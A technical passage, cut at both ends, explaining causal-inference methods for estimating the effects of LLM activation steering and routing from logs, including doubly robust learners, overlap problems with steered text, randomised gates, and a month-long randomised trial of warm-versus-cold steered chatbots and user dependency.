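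| Propensity | Outcome model | Estimated effect, hard | Estimated effect, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | +10.0 | +5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | +10.0 | +5.0 |
| Wrong | Right | +10.0 | +5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −29.6 | −31.4 |

If the outcome model is right, the gaps between outcomes and predictions average zero, so their weights don't matter. If the propensity is right, the weighted gaps average to the outcome model's error, so adding them removes that error.

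In practice both components are somewhat wrong, and the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, which is usually much smaller than either error. Suppose the model of steered outcomes predicts 10 points too low, and the estimated propensity is 0.55 when the true one is 0.5. The bias from the steered side is then 10 × 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.9 points. Kennedy proves more generally that, apart from constant factors, the squared error of the DR-learner exceeds that of an analyst who could see both outcomes by at most the product of the two components' squared errors.

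The R-learner is robust to errors in m(x) in the same way, but it depends more on the propensity. With the correct m and a propensity of 0.5 for every prompt, it would estimate 3.6 points for hard prompts and 1.8 for easy ones. For one type of regression, Nie and Wager show that it can be as accurate as if m and e were known exactly, provided that the errors in both shrink faster than n^(−1/4). At that rate, halving an error takes sixteen times as much data, which is slow enough for many flexible methods to achieve.

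A steering team may be able to look up the propensity because it wrote the gate, whereas most medical researchers have to guess how doctors chose their patients' treatments.

### Cross-fitting

These guarantees fail if the analyst uses the same outcomes to fit the components and to estimate the effect. A flexible outcome model can memorise its training data. If it does, the gaps between its predictions and the outcomes are all zero, so the DR-learner has no correction to make and reduces to a T-learner.

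Cross-fitting prevents this. In Kennedy's version, the analyst:

1. divides the prompts at random into three parts;
2. fits the propensity on one part and the two outcome models on another;
3. computes the pseudo-outcomes on the remaining part and regresses them on the covariates;
4. repeats this with the parts in different roles, so that each supplies the pseudo-outcomes once, and averages the three estimates.

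Nie and Wager's method needs only two stages, with each prompt's m(x) and e(x) coming from models fitted without that prompt. A chat log should probably be split into parts by user rather than by prompt, because people often rephrase a question and try again. If the two versions fall in different parts, the outcome model used for one has been fitted to the outcome of a near-duplicate.

### Causal forests

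A causal tree divides prompts into groups, called leaves, using yes-or-no questions about their covariates, such as whether the prompt is longer than 50 tokens. The estimated effect in each leaf is the average outcome of the steered prompts minus that of the unsteered ones. The algorithm selects the questions that make these estimates differ as much as possible between leaves. A causal forest averages many such trees, each grown on a random subset of the data.

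If we search thousands of questions to build a tree, some of the resulting groups will show a benefit from steering just by chance. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, therefore require trees to be honest, meaning that within a tree, no outcome is used both to choose the questions and to estimate the effects in the leaves. One way to do this is to choose the questions with half of the tree's data and estimate the effects with the other half. The split changes from tree to tree, so across the forest every prompt is used for both. Wager and Athey prove that with honest trees and some further conditions, the estimates converge to the true CATE and have valid confidence intervals.

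The search for differing effects can miss a confounder. If steering had helped hard and easy prompts equally, splitting them by difficulty would remove the bias but produce two leaves with the same effect, so the search would not immediately favor that split. Wager and Athey suggest trees that choose their questions by predicting which prompts were treated. Here, that would separate hard prompts from easy ones. A later version of the causal forest instead subtracts m(x) and e(x), as the R-learner does, before looking for groups.

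Forests also need far more data as the number of covariates grows, so thousands of raw activations would have to be compressed. Aguilar and colleagues warn that S-, T- and R-learners can perform poorly on small datasets, and favour Bayesian causal forests. These use one set of trees for the outcome and another for the effect, and pull estimated differences in effect towards zero unless the data clearly support them.

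### Meta-Router

*Meta-Router* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies the R-learner and the DR-learner to individual queries. Its router chooses between an expensive language model and a cheap one. Both models answer every query, and the outcome is the quality of the expensive model's answer relative to the cheap one's. The treatment is the kind of evaluation used to compare the answers, not the choice of model. A = 1 means a gold-standard evaluation, such as grading by experts or with a detailed rubric, and A = 0 means a cheaper judgement of which answer seems better.

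Write G(q) for the average quality gain on query q under gold-standard evaluation and P(q) for the average gain under preference evaluation. The CATE is then:

Δ(q) = G(q) − P(q)

Δ(q) is the bias of the preference label on query q, with the sign reversed. The method estimates Δ(q), adds it to each preference label, and trains the final router on the corrected labels together with the gold-standard ones. The router uses the expensive model when the predicted gain from doing so exceeds a cost w.

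The experiment used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading rubrics that 262 physicians helped create. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the expensive model and Gemma 3 12B the cheap one. GPT-5-mini produced both kinds of label. For the gold-standard label, it scored each answer against the rubric. For the preference label, it compared the two answers without the rubric and picked the better one or called a tie. In each of 100 repetitions, Zhang and colleagues set aside 500 queries for testing, then gave 100, 500 or 1,000 of the others a gold-standard label and the rest a preference label.

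They compared the routers by the total quality gain on the test queries each sent to the expensive model, with every router using that model equally often. Routers with corrected labels did better than all the others except a benchmark router that had gold-standard labels for every query. Their advantage was greatest when gold-standard labels were scarce. The R-learner consistently beat the DR-learner. Pooling gold-standard and preference labels without correction gave little improvement over sending queries at random. With 100 gold-standard labels among 4,500, a pooled regression mostly estimates P(q), because 98% of its labels are preferences.

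The experiment tests whether the learners can estimate a varying effect well enough to be useful when as few as 2% of the units are treated. The evidence is indirect, because a router can choose well with a mediocre estimate of Δ(q). The researchers had collected both evaluations for every query, so they could also have compared the estimates with the observed differences. The experiment does not test whether the learners can remove confounding, because the researchers assigned the labels at random. Every query had the same propensity, so a plain comparison between the two groups would have been fair.

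Several things would change if the treatment were steering:

| | Meta-Router | A steering log |
|---|---|---|
| Treated (A = 1) | Gold-standard evaluation | Steered answer |
| Untreated (A = 0) | Preference evaluation | Unsteered answer |
| Outcome | Quality gain of one model over another | Quality of the one answer given |
| CATE | Correction to a label | Effect of steering |
| What determines A | A random split | The gate |
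| Use of the CATE | Improving the router's training data | Deciding whether to steer |

The estimated CATE directly determines whether to steer a prompt, so an error matters most where the effect is close to the minimum that would justify steering. The propensity would vary from prompt to prompt, and estimating it poorly could hurt the R-learner more than the DR-learner. The two learners may therefore rank differently here than they did on HealthBench.

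*Meta-Router* could also apply to steering with almost no changes. The steered and unsteered versions of one model would replace the two language models, and both would answer every prompt. Experts would grade a few hundred pairs of answers, and a judge model would grade the rest. The treatment would still be the kind of evaluation, expert or judge, but G(q) would be the effect of steering on prompt q. This design suits a team that can afford to run every prompt both ways but not to have experts grade every pair.

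### Learning from a router's own log

In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) use data in which the treatment is the language model and each query has an outcome from only one model. Such data are much closer to a steering log. They score each answer by its accuracy minus λ times its cost, and use a doubly robust formula to estimate the scores of the models that did not answer. Their preferred method trains a router to minimise regret, the gap between the best available score and the score of the model it picks.

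They tested this on SPROUT, a benchmark of 44,241 prompts that 13 models had all answered. To imitate a log, they kept one model's answer per prompt and hid the rest. The results below are for λ = 0, where only accuracy counts.

| Router | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ignores how the log chose models | 66.9 |
| Separate outcome model for each language model | 83.3 |
| Regression on doubly robust scores | 83.5 |
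| Regret minimisation on doubly robust scores | 85.0 |
| Trained on all 13 outcomes | 86.0 |

Most of the improvement came from fitting a separate outcome model for each language model, which is a T-learner with 13 groups and uses no propensities. Switching to doubly robust scores added 0.2 points in this test, less than the variation between repetitions. It is still encouraging that the router lost only one point from having a single outcome per prompt.

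To simulate the log, Tsiourvas and colleagues chose a model for each prompt with probability proportional to e^a, where a is the model's accuracy on that prompt. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that got the prompt right was about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that got it wrong. The choice therefore depended on the potential outcomes, which violates the paper's assumption of no unmeasured confounding. A model that answers half of some kind of prompt correctly would have a success rate of roughly 70% in such a log.

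This probably had little effect on the results because it made every model look better in a similar way, so their ranking changed little. A steering gate that detects likely failures would instead make steering look worse and not steering look better, as in the opening example.

Random assignment removes the problem. In one setting of *RouterWorld* (2026), the router learns from a log that records one model's outcome for each task, with the model chosen uniformly at random, so every propensity is known and equal. In a second setting, the router learns in stages, and its own choices determine which outcomes it sees next. The same would be true of a steering gate retrained on its own log. Once the gate stopped steering some kind of prompt, the log would gain no new evidence on whether steering helps there.

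### Signals missing from the log

All the estimators above assume that there is no unmeasured confounding. If the log in the opening example had not recorded difficulty, an analyst would estimate a propensity of 0.5 for every prompt, and success rates of 44.5% with steering and 75% without. These estimates fit the available data perfectly, but they are the wrong propensity and the wrong outcome model from the earlier table, so the DR-learner would give an average effect of −30.5 points. Double robustness protects against poorly fitted models but doesn't correct for missing variables. More data would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

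Logged text is especially likely to omit information the gate used. If a user asks, "Is it safe to take this twice a day?", the gate may have read the drug's name earlier in the conversation, while the log kept only the last message. A gate might also use a probe's score, a flag on the user's account or an operator's manual override. A signal present in the text can also be lost when the analyst compresses the embedding to a few dozen numbers, as *Meta-Router* did. Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to adjust for confounding in routing.

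Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding*, derive the bias from comparing treated and untreated cases with the same text t, when the true confounders X are only partly visible in it:

bias(t) = (E[μ₁(X) | A = 1, t] − E[μ₁(X) | t]) − (E[μ₀(X) | A = 0, t] − E[μ₀(X) | t])

The first bracket is the steered prompts' expected success under steering minus that of all prompts with the same text. The second is the unsteered prompts' expected success without steering minus that of all prompts with the same text. If the text in the example reveals nothing about difficulty, the first bracket is 44.5 − 62.5 = −18 points and the second is 75 − 55 = +20 points. The bias is therefore −18 − 20 = −38 points, so the estimated effect is −30.5 points when the true effect is +7.5.

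Their remedy applies when the training data contain the true confounders but the deployed system will receive only text. In their medical example, the training data are full patient records, and the later input is a patient's own description of symptoms. They compute doubly robust pseudo-outcomes from the full records, have a language model write a matching description for each patient, and regress the pseudo-outcomes on those descriptions. A steering team could skip generating text because its log already contains the prompts. It would compute the pseudo-outcomes using the gate's signals and regress them on the prompts alone. In the example, a policy without access to difficulty would correctly estimate a gain of 7.5 points for every prompt.

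If nobody kept the signals, the log can only give a range for the average effect. The 1,000 steered prompts had 445 successes, and without assumptions about the gate, steering might have worked on anywhere from none to all of the other 1,000. Steering all 2,000 prompts would therefore have produced a success rate between 22% and 72%. By the same reasoning, steering none would have produced a rate between 37.5% and 87.5%, so the average effect lies between −65 and +35 percentage points. Assumptions about how strongly a hidden signal could have influenced the gate would narrow this range. Frauen and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis when adjustment may be incomplete.

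Engineers can recover some lost signals. If the gate used a probe on the activations of a model with frozen weights, they can recompute the scores by running the logged prompts through the model again. But if the gate steers whenever the score passes a fixed threshold, steered and unsteered prompts have no overlap in scores, so knowing the scores does not help estimate the effect of steering on prompts far from the threshold.

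New randomised data are more reliable than logs. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), which combines observational and randomised data to evaluate language models, notes that standard methods for learning from logs assume no hidden confounding. It adds that choosing between model families in deployment would still require a live randomised trial.

For steering, such a trial can be a permanent part of the gate. The gate turns its signals into a probability instead of applying a threshold, steers with that probability, and records it. Even if the signals are lost, inverse probability weighting with the recorded probabilities remains valid, and so does a DR-learner that uses them in place of an estimated e(x). In the opening example, weighting would still give an average effect of +7.5 points if the log omitted difficulty but kept each prompt's probability of being steered, 0.9 or 0.1.

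## Missing overlap when the text reveals the treatment: experiments with steered text

If a log omits the gate's signals, the comparison is biased, and the usual remedy is to adjust for more covariates. But covariates that describe each prompt in enough detail may also reveal whether the gate steered it. Overlap then fails, because the gate steered either all or none of the prompts that look alike. This problem arises easily in experiments on text, since a detailed numerical summary of a text usually includes the treatment itself.

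### The trait is the treatment

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* uses steering to study how readers react to traits in a text. For example, to study what makes a comment at a city council meeting seem civil, an experimenter could generate comments that are more or less insulting and ask people to rate them. The treatment is the trait in the finished text, and steering is only the way to produce it.

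The researchers steer with features from a sparse autoencoder. Each feature has a direction d, which they add to the activation a in proportion to the activation's length:

a becomes a + α × |a| × d

Three models replied to 300 texts from each of three datasets (council comments, political advertisements and Reddit comments) at 25 steering strengths between 0 and 1.2, producing 607,500 replies across all the features. The researchers measured the trait's intensity in each reply as the average cosine similarity between d and the activations at the reply's tokens. A judge model filtered out incoherent replies. Of the remaining replies, the fifth with the highest intensity counted as treated (T = 1) and the fifth with the lowest as untreated (T = 0).

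Steering for one trait often changes others. In one example, a resident asks the council to ban leaf blowers. Without steering, Qwen's reply supports a city-wide ban. With the "insults" feature at α = 0.2, the reply argues that a ban could hurt businesses, and at 0.5 it mocks the resident's "failed attempts at relevance". Raters who dislike the last reply may object to the insults or to the lack of support for the ban.

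Each text received every strength, so comparing strengths would give the total effect of steering on readers without any adjustment. The missing overlap matters because the researchers instead want the effect of the insults alone, with the position on the ban and everything else held constant.

### How an embedding removes overlap

The natural way to hold everything else constant is to adjust for an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the reply. A good embedding captures both the position on the ban and the insults. In the study, embeddings predicted the treatment almost perfectly, which pushes the propensities towards 0 or 1. No polite reply has an embedding like that of an insulting one, so the analyst has no comparable pairs. A weaker embedding might miss the insults, but it might also miss the position on the ban and leave the confounding in place.

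*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) calls this the fidelity-overlap trade-off and measures both sides. Fidelity is the average squared error of the outcome model, and overlap is the average squared weight from the propensities. Lower values are better for both. The paper's upper bound on the bias from omitted information grows with the product of the two, so improving one measure helps little if the other gets much worse.

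Even without text, adding covariates makes it more plausible that the analyst has measured every confounder, but also makes the treatment easier to predict. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, show how overlap limits the differences between treated and untreated groups as the number of covariates grows. Suppose half of the units receive the treatment, every propensity lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the covariates are uncorrelated within each group. With 100 covariates, the treated and untreated averages can then differ by at most 0.27 standard deviations, averaged over the covariates. With 4,096, the number of activations per token at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the limit is 0.04. Real activations are correlated, which loosens the limit.

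D'Amour and colleagues also provide a simple check for overlap. The share of units with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 is at most the error rate of the best possible classifier of treatment, divided by 0.1. If a classifier mislabels 2% of texts, at most 20% of texts can have propensities in that range.

### Residualisation step by step

The study's solution is to remove the treatment information from the embedding before adjusting for it:

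1. Compute an embedding of each reply and rotate its axes by principal component analysis, so that the first axis captures the most variation, the second the next most, and so on.
2. For each axis, predict the replies' coordinates from T alone, using a model fitted to other replies.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual coordinate and keep the remainder, called the residual.
4. Use the residuals as covariates in an R-learner, with random forests for the outcome and the propensity.

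Because T has only two values, the prediction in the second step is roughly the average coordinate of the treated or the untreated replies. Subtracting it gives both groups the same average on every axis. As a shortcut, the researchers also tried dropping the first axis, which carried most of the treatment information, especially for features that responded well to steering.

A theorem bounds the bias that remains after residualisation. It assumes some overlap given the residualised embedding. It also assumes that, among replies with the same residualised embedding, treated and untreated ones differ by at most δ in their other traits, and that a one-unit difference in those traits changes the expected outcome by at most L. The bias is then at most 2Lδ, though the proof gives a tighter bound of Lδ. The theorem takes δ as given, but residualisation might leave δ large, and nobody can check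 this directly without a separate measurement of the other traits.

### Results with a known effect

The researchers simulated the outcomes instead of having people rate the replies. They used 200 combinations of formulas and set the true average effect to 5. The table shows the average size of the bias for features that responded adequately to steering.

| Model | Raw embedding | Residualised on every axis | First axis dropped |
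|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

The typical error of the CATE estimates also fell, from about 4.5 to between 2.0 and 2.5. The bias with the raw embedding was around 4, probably because the R-learner found almost no effect. When the propensity matches the treatment, A − e(x) is close to zero for every reply, and the complexity penalty pulls the estimate towards zero.

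Residualising every axis sometimes failed badly for features that responded weakly to steering. On Qwen, the average bias for these features was 379, compared with 1.78 with the raw embedding and 0.80 when the researchers dropped the first axis. The standard deviation was 1,279, so a few extreme runs probably account for most of the average.

The simulation also favours residualisation. The researchers generated the outcomes from T and the residualised embedding, so the part they had removed had no effect of its own. Where the formulas are linear, the outcomes contain no confounding on average, because both groups have the same average on every axis of the residualised embedding. A plain difference in means would then also have been about right, but the study compares residualised embeddings only with raw ones.

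### If the removed part affects the outcome

Suppose insults lower a civility rating by 2 points and opposing the ban lowers it by 1. Suppose also that 80% of the insulting replies oppose the ban, compared with 20% of the polite ones. The raw difference between the groups is −2 − (0.8 − 0.2) × 1 = −2.6. Comparing replies that take the same position gives the correct effect, −2.

Coding opposition as 1 and support as 0 and then residualising gives the insulting replies values of 0.2 and −0.8 and the polite ones 0.8 and −0.2, so both groups average zero. A linear regression on T and these residuals gives −2.6 again, because adjusting for a covariate with equal averages in both groups doesn't change the difference between them. A more flexible model can recover the treatment from the residuals because all four values are distinct, so overlap fails as before.

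Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, found the same loss with a related method. They simulated documents as mixtures of topics, two of which defined the treatment, and set the true effect to 0.5. Their methods included LEACE, which erases everything a linear classifier could use to predict the treatment, and masking, which deletes the words that define the treatment before computing the covariates. All results below except those in the first row come from a doubly robust estimator.

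| Covariates | Bias | Propensities outside 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | |
| All topics | 0.020 | 99.98% |
| All topics after LEACE | 0.110 | 0.02% |
| Topics after masking | 0.009 | 1.7% |

LEACE restored overlap but left as much bias as making no adjustment. It did worse than ignoring the overlap failure, probably because the outcome in this simulation was linear in the topics, so the outcome model could extrapolate safely. Neubrander and colleagues did not test the residualisation of steered text. But residualisation, like LEACE, equalises the group averages, so it is likely to lose confounders in the same way.

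Masking works best when a list of words defines the trait. Such a list is harder to write for an autoencoder feature, whose intensity depends on every token. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, reduce each text to two numbers, its predicted outcomes with and without the treatment. This should discard information that predicts the treatment but not the outcome. But when Neubrander and colleagues tried this estimator on Amazon reviews, typically only 2% to 6% of the propensities fell between 0.1 and 0.9.

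Sood's proposal, which has no experimental results yet, would remove less. It learns the trait's direction from pairs of texts that differ mainly in that trait, then splits each activation into a coordinate z along that direction, used as the treatment, and a remainder r, used as the control. The remainder can keep confounders such as the position on the ban, but it may still predict z, so Sood must assume that z varies among texts with the same r. Sood also warns that if the trait affects readers partly through something in r, controlling for r removes that part of the effect.

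### A gate with a fixed threshold

When steering is the treatment, the analyst can adjust for the prompt and leave the steered text out of the covariates. This prevents the wording of the reply from revealing whether it was steered, though the gate's score can still reveal it.

Suppose a gate steers exactly when a score s, computed from the prompt's activations, is at least 0.6, and the log records the score. Adjusting for s removes the confounding, because nothing else influenced the decision, but as noted earlier it leaves no overlap. With every propensity at 0 or 1, the DR-learner's formula would divide by zero. In an invented log, the success rates follow two lines:

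without steering, seen only below 0.6: (90 − 50s)%

with steering, seen only from 0.6 upwards: (92 − 40s)%

At the threshold, the lines give 60% and 68%, so steering adds 8 percentage points. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that prompts scoring just below 0.6 are like those scoring just above it, apart from the steering. An operator can use the estimate to decide whether to move the threshold slightly. Here, lowering it a little would probably increase the success rate, because steering still helps at the threshold.

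At a score of 0.9, however, the log contains only steered prompts, which succeed 56% of the time. Extending the first line gives a 45% success rate without steering, an effect of +11 points. A random forest would instead predict roughly the last value in its training data, 60%, which gives −4 points. Both models fit the log equally well, so the choice between them determines the sign of the estimated effect.

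*Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) distinguishes interpolation, which estimates a missing outcome from cases on all sides, from extrapolation beyond the observed cases. A threshold on a single score always requires extrapolation. D'Amour and colleagues point out that assuming a constant effect would justify this extrapolation. The 8-point effect at the threshold would then apply everywhere. But this assumption rules out the differences between prompts that the analysis was meant to find.

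### The cost of rare exceptions

Overlap can hold formally and still be too weak to use. If a gate steers a certain kind of prompt 1% of the time, inverse probability weighting gives each steered prompt of that kind a weight of 1 / 0.01 = 100, so one lucky success counts as 100 successes.

The best achievable precision has a formula, which D'Amour and colleagues use to explain why overlap matters. For n prompts with the same propensity e and the same average effect, it reduces to:

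variance of the estimated effect = [v₁ / e + v₀ / (1 − e)] / n

Here v₁ and v₀ are the variances of the outcome with and without steering. The table assumes success rates near 50%, so both are about 0.25.

| Chance of steering | Weight of a steered prompt | Prompts needed for a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2,500 |
| 5% | 20 | about 13,200 |
| 1% | 100 | about 63,100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 625,600 |

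Analysts often trim the data by dropping prompts with extreme propensities. This reduces the variance, but the estimate then describes only the remaining prompts. With a sharp gate, those would be the borderline cases, and the operator would learn nothing about the effect on prompts that the gate almost always or almost never steers.

### Reversing 5% of decisions

The randomised gate described earlier solves this problem if every prompt has a reasonable chance of either condition. The simplest version keeps the threshold but reverses the decision on a random 5% of prompts. The propensity is then 0.95 above the threshold and 0.05 below it, and no weight exceeds 20. (Deciding 5% of cases by a fair coin would reverse only half of them, so the largest weight would be 40.)

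In an invented month with 100,000 prompts, 20,000 score above the threshold and 80,000 below:

| Score | Steered | Success with steering | Not steered | Success without steering | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 19,000 | 60% | 1,000 | 52% | +8 points |
| Below the threshold | 4,000 | 73% | 76,000 | 75% | −2 points |

The 95% margin of error is about 3.2 points for prompts above the threshold and 1.4 points for those below it. The gate therefore steers the right group, and steering every prompt would harm the other group. The average effect over all prompts is 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.

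The experiment lowers the month's overall success rate by 0.16 percentage points. It loses 80 successes by withholding steering from 1,000 prompts whose success rate steering would raise by 8 points, and another 80 by steering 4,000 prompts whose success rate steering lowers by 2 points.

Effects in smaller groups take longer to estimate precisely. Among 1,000 high-scoring prompts on one topic, only about 50 would go unsteered, and the standard error of the effect would be about 7 points. The operator could run the experiment for longer, or reverse more of the gate's decisions near the threshold, where its choice probably matters least.

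Some reversals may be unacceptable, such as withholding steering that prevents dangerous medical advice. D'Amour and colleagues note that one-sided overlap is enough for some questions. The operator can learn whether steering benefits the currently steered prompts by withholding it from only a few of them, and whether to extend steering by steering only a few of the others. The experiment excludes prompts that must always receive the same condition, so its results do not cover them.

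Randomisation also preserves overlap when there are many covariates. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if the propensity depends only on some summary of the covariates, overlap in that summary guarantees overlap in all of them. Here the summary is which side of the threshold an input falls on, so the analyst can look for ways the effect varies with thousands of activations without losing overlap.

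The analyst should still use the recorded probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) shows that propensities estimated from full texts can become extreme even when the true assignment is well balanced. A flexible model of the gate's decisions could also produce estimates that are too extreme, by memorising which prompts happened to be reversed.

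### Randomising the strength

Some systems choose how strongly to steer each prompt. If the strength is a fixed function of the score, such as α = 4s, all prompts with the same score are steered equally strongly, and there is no threshold with different conditions on either side. When strength varies, the probability density of each strength given the covariates takes the place of the propensity. Overlap requires this density to be above zero across the range of strengths the analyst wants to compare.

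One way to restore overlap is to draw the steering strength at random for 5% of prompts. Suppose 20,000 prompts have scores near 0.5 and would normally receive α = 2. If 1,000 of them instead receive a strength drawn evenly between 0 and 4, about 250 will fall between 3 and 4, so the success rate in that interval can be estimated with a standard error of about 3 points. This range lets us estimate the success rate from no steering to double the usual strength, but the highest strengths may produce incoherent answers.

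The alternative is to add a small random amount, between −0.5 and +0.5, to the strength for every prompt. All 20,000 prompts then contribute, and the slope of the success rate around α = 2 has a standard error of about 1.2 points per unit of strength. The slope shows whether a slightly higher or lower strength would be better for such prompts. It can't show whether steering them is better than not steering them, because none of them receives a strength near zero.

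## Effects on people, and the share harmed: a randomised trial of steered chatbots

Randomly assigning steering strengths can also show how a steered model affects the people who talk to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots steered at one of five strengths and followed them for a month. Such a trial can estimate average effects well, but it can only set limits on how many people the steering harmed, because each person's outcome is observed under only one assigned strength.

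### A month of conversations

The vector changes how "relationship-seeking" Llama-3.1-70B is. Its replies contain more humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience at positive strengths, and are cold and formal at negative ones. Kirk and colleagues trained the vector by adjusting its numbers until adding it made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made cold ones more likely. In a calibration study with 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the model seemed rose linearly as the strength increased from −1 to +1, with no significant loss of coherence.

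The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. It randomly assigned each person one steering strength for the whole period (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). It also randomised whether they discussed emotional and personal matters or UK politics, and whether the chatbot remembered their earlier conversations. A separate trial gave 1,506 people a single session and questioned them again a month later.

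The table compares the two positive strengths (the warm group) with the two negative ones (the cold group) on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| Likeable | +5.4 | 3.4 to 7.5 |
| Helpful | +0.2 | −1.9 to 2.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | 11.7 to 17.3 |

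People in the warm group also felt 6.0 points sadder when each week's conversations ended. The warm chatbots' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Sadness at parting rose in both groups, but faster in the warm one.

Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship were all highest at a steering strength of about +0.5 and lower at +1, so pooling the two strengths combines treatments with different average effects. The peak describes the average response, and some people may have responded most strongly to +1 or to 0. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama steered at +0.28.

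The cold group also used steered chatbots, so these differences do not show the effect of steering an ordinary model. The slopes that Tan and colleagues fitted do not show that effect either.

Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to wellbeing. The warm group's emotional health differed from the cold group's by −0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.10 to 0.06) and its social health by +0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13). These intervals rule out an average benefit much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation, but the effects on individuals could still have been larger if the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

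People who discussed emotional matters relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, by 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 in the fourth. They also finished with slightly worse emotional health (−0.09 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.17 to −0.02). This difference may have arisen because discussing politics improved emotional health, rather than because discussing emotional matters harmed it. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health, and those who discussed emotional matters had about the same. That comparison is weaker evidence because Kirk and colleagues did not randomise people between the two trials.

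### Why nobody can have both chatbots

Each participant has five potential outcomes, one for each steering strength, and the trial records one of them. Observing two would require the same person to spend one month with a warm chatbot and another with a cold one.

The second month would not be comparable with the first. After four weeks with a warm chatbot, a person would start using the cold one with an attachment already formed, the novelty worn off and perhaps a new view of what AI is. N-of-1 trials have the same problem, called carry-over. Randomising the order of the chatbots would help an analyst estimate the average carry-over, but not how much of one person's change came from the first chatbot.

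Resetting the model does not help, because the experimenter cannot reset the person. The experimenter also cannot replay the conversation at another steering strength, because the person would have replied differently to a colder chatbot.

Quick judgements are easier to compare within the same person. In the calibration study, each participant rated three prepared conversations at different steering strengths, in random order. Reading a cold conversation may make the next one seem warmer, but this is a much smaller problem than attachment formed over a month.

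### Profiles that form during treatment

In the trial, 23.0% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. They fitted a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each participant. Liking was based on daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and wanting on weekly ratings of sadness at parting. The pattern is a warning sign rather than a diagnosis, and it depends only on the direction of the two trends, so a slope just above zero counts the same as a steep one.

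It might seem natural to ask whether warm steering is worse for the wellbeing of people with this profile. But steering affects who develops the profile, so this comparison has the same problem as comparing patients by their early response to a drug. Take an invented example with 100 people whose wellbeing steering does not change at all:

| Number of people | Profile with a warm chatbot | Profile with a cold chatbot | Wellbeing with either |
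|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | yes | yes | 60 |
| 10 | yes | no | 40 |
| 6 | no | yes | 60 |
| 69 | no | no | 60 |

With a warm chatbot, 25 people have the profile, and their average wellbeing is 52. With a cold one, 21 have it, and their average is 60. Comparing people with the profile would suggest that the warm chatbot lowers wellbeing by 8 points, although steering harmed nobody's wellbeing.

The profile is therefore an outcome and cannot serve as a covariate. An operator also could not use it to decide who should get a steered chatbot, because the profile is known only after a month of treatment.

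Covariates have to come from the survey that participants answered before their first conversation. Kirk and colleagues used these answers in exploratory analyses and concluded that religious people, racial minorities, heavy AI users, lonelier people and those already enthusiastic about relationship-seeking AI were more susceptible. However, their basic model adds a separate term for each characteristic to the effect of the chatbot, so a positive coefficient for loneliness means that lonelier people scored higher with any chatbot. That could be true even if warm steering affected everyone equally. The researchers also fitted models in which the effect of a warm chatbot combined with emotional topics could vary with each characteristic, and such models estimate the differences between people that a CATE describes.

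### A number needed to harm of 23

The number needed to harm is one divided by the difference in risk between two groups. Kirk and colleagues compared warm steering with cold and reported a number needed to harm of 23 for the dependency profile, with an odds ratio of 1.28. Together, these figures imply that about 25.1% of the warm group and 20.7% of the cold group had the profile.

Per 1,000 people, there would be 251 cases with warm chatbots and 207 with cold ones. The difference of 44 is a net change, like a change in accuracy. It would also be 44 if 244 people developed the profile only with a warm chatbot and 200 only with a cold one. A number needed to harm of 23 therefore does not mean that steering harms one person in 23 and has no effect on the others.

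The figure is also imprecise. With roughly 800 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4.1 points, so the true difference could be close to zero or above 8 points. In a subgroup a quarter of the size, the margin would be about 8 points, nearly twice the estimated effect, so fitting a causal forest to this trial would have little chance of showing who is at risk.

An earlier version of the paper gave a number needed to harm of 20 for warm steering, 28 for emotional topics, and 12 for warm steering on emotional topics compared with cold steering on political topics. The last number is not evidence that emotional topics make warm steering more harmful. When the groups are of equal size, the combined difference in risk always equals the sum of the two separate ones, and 1/20 + 1/28 is about 1/12. All three numbers would be the same whether warm steering raised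 the risk by 5 percentage points in both kinds of conversation, or by 10 points in emotional ones and not at all in political ones.

### Bounds on the share harmed

Although nobody can observe the share harmed in such a trial, the two rates limit it. Call a bad outcome's rate p₁ with treatment and p₀ without it. Everyone belongs to one of four types:

| Type | With treatment | Without treatment | Share |
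|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | bad | good | h |
| Spared | good | bad | s |
| Bad either way | bad | bad | b |
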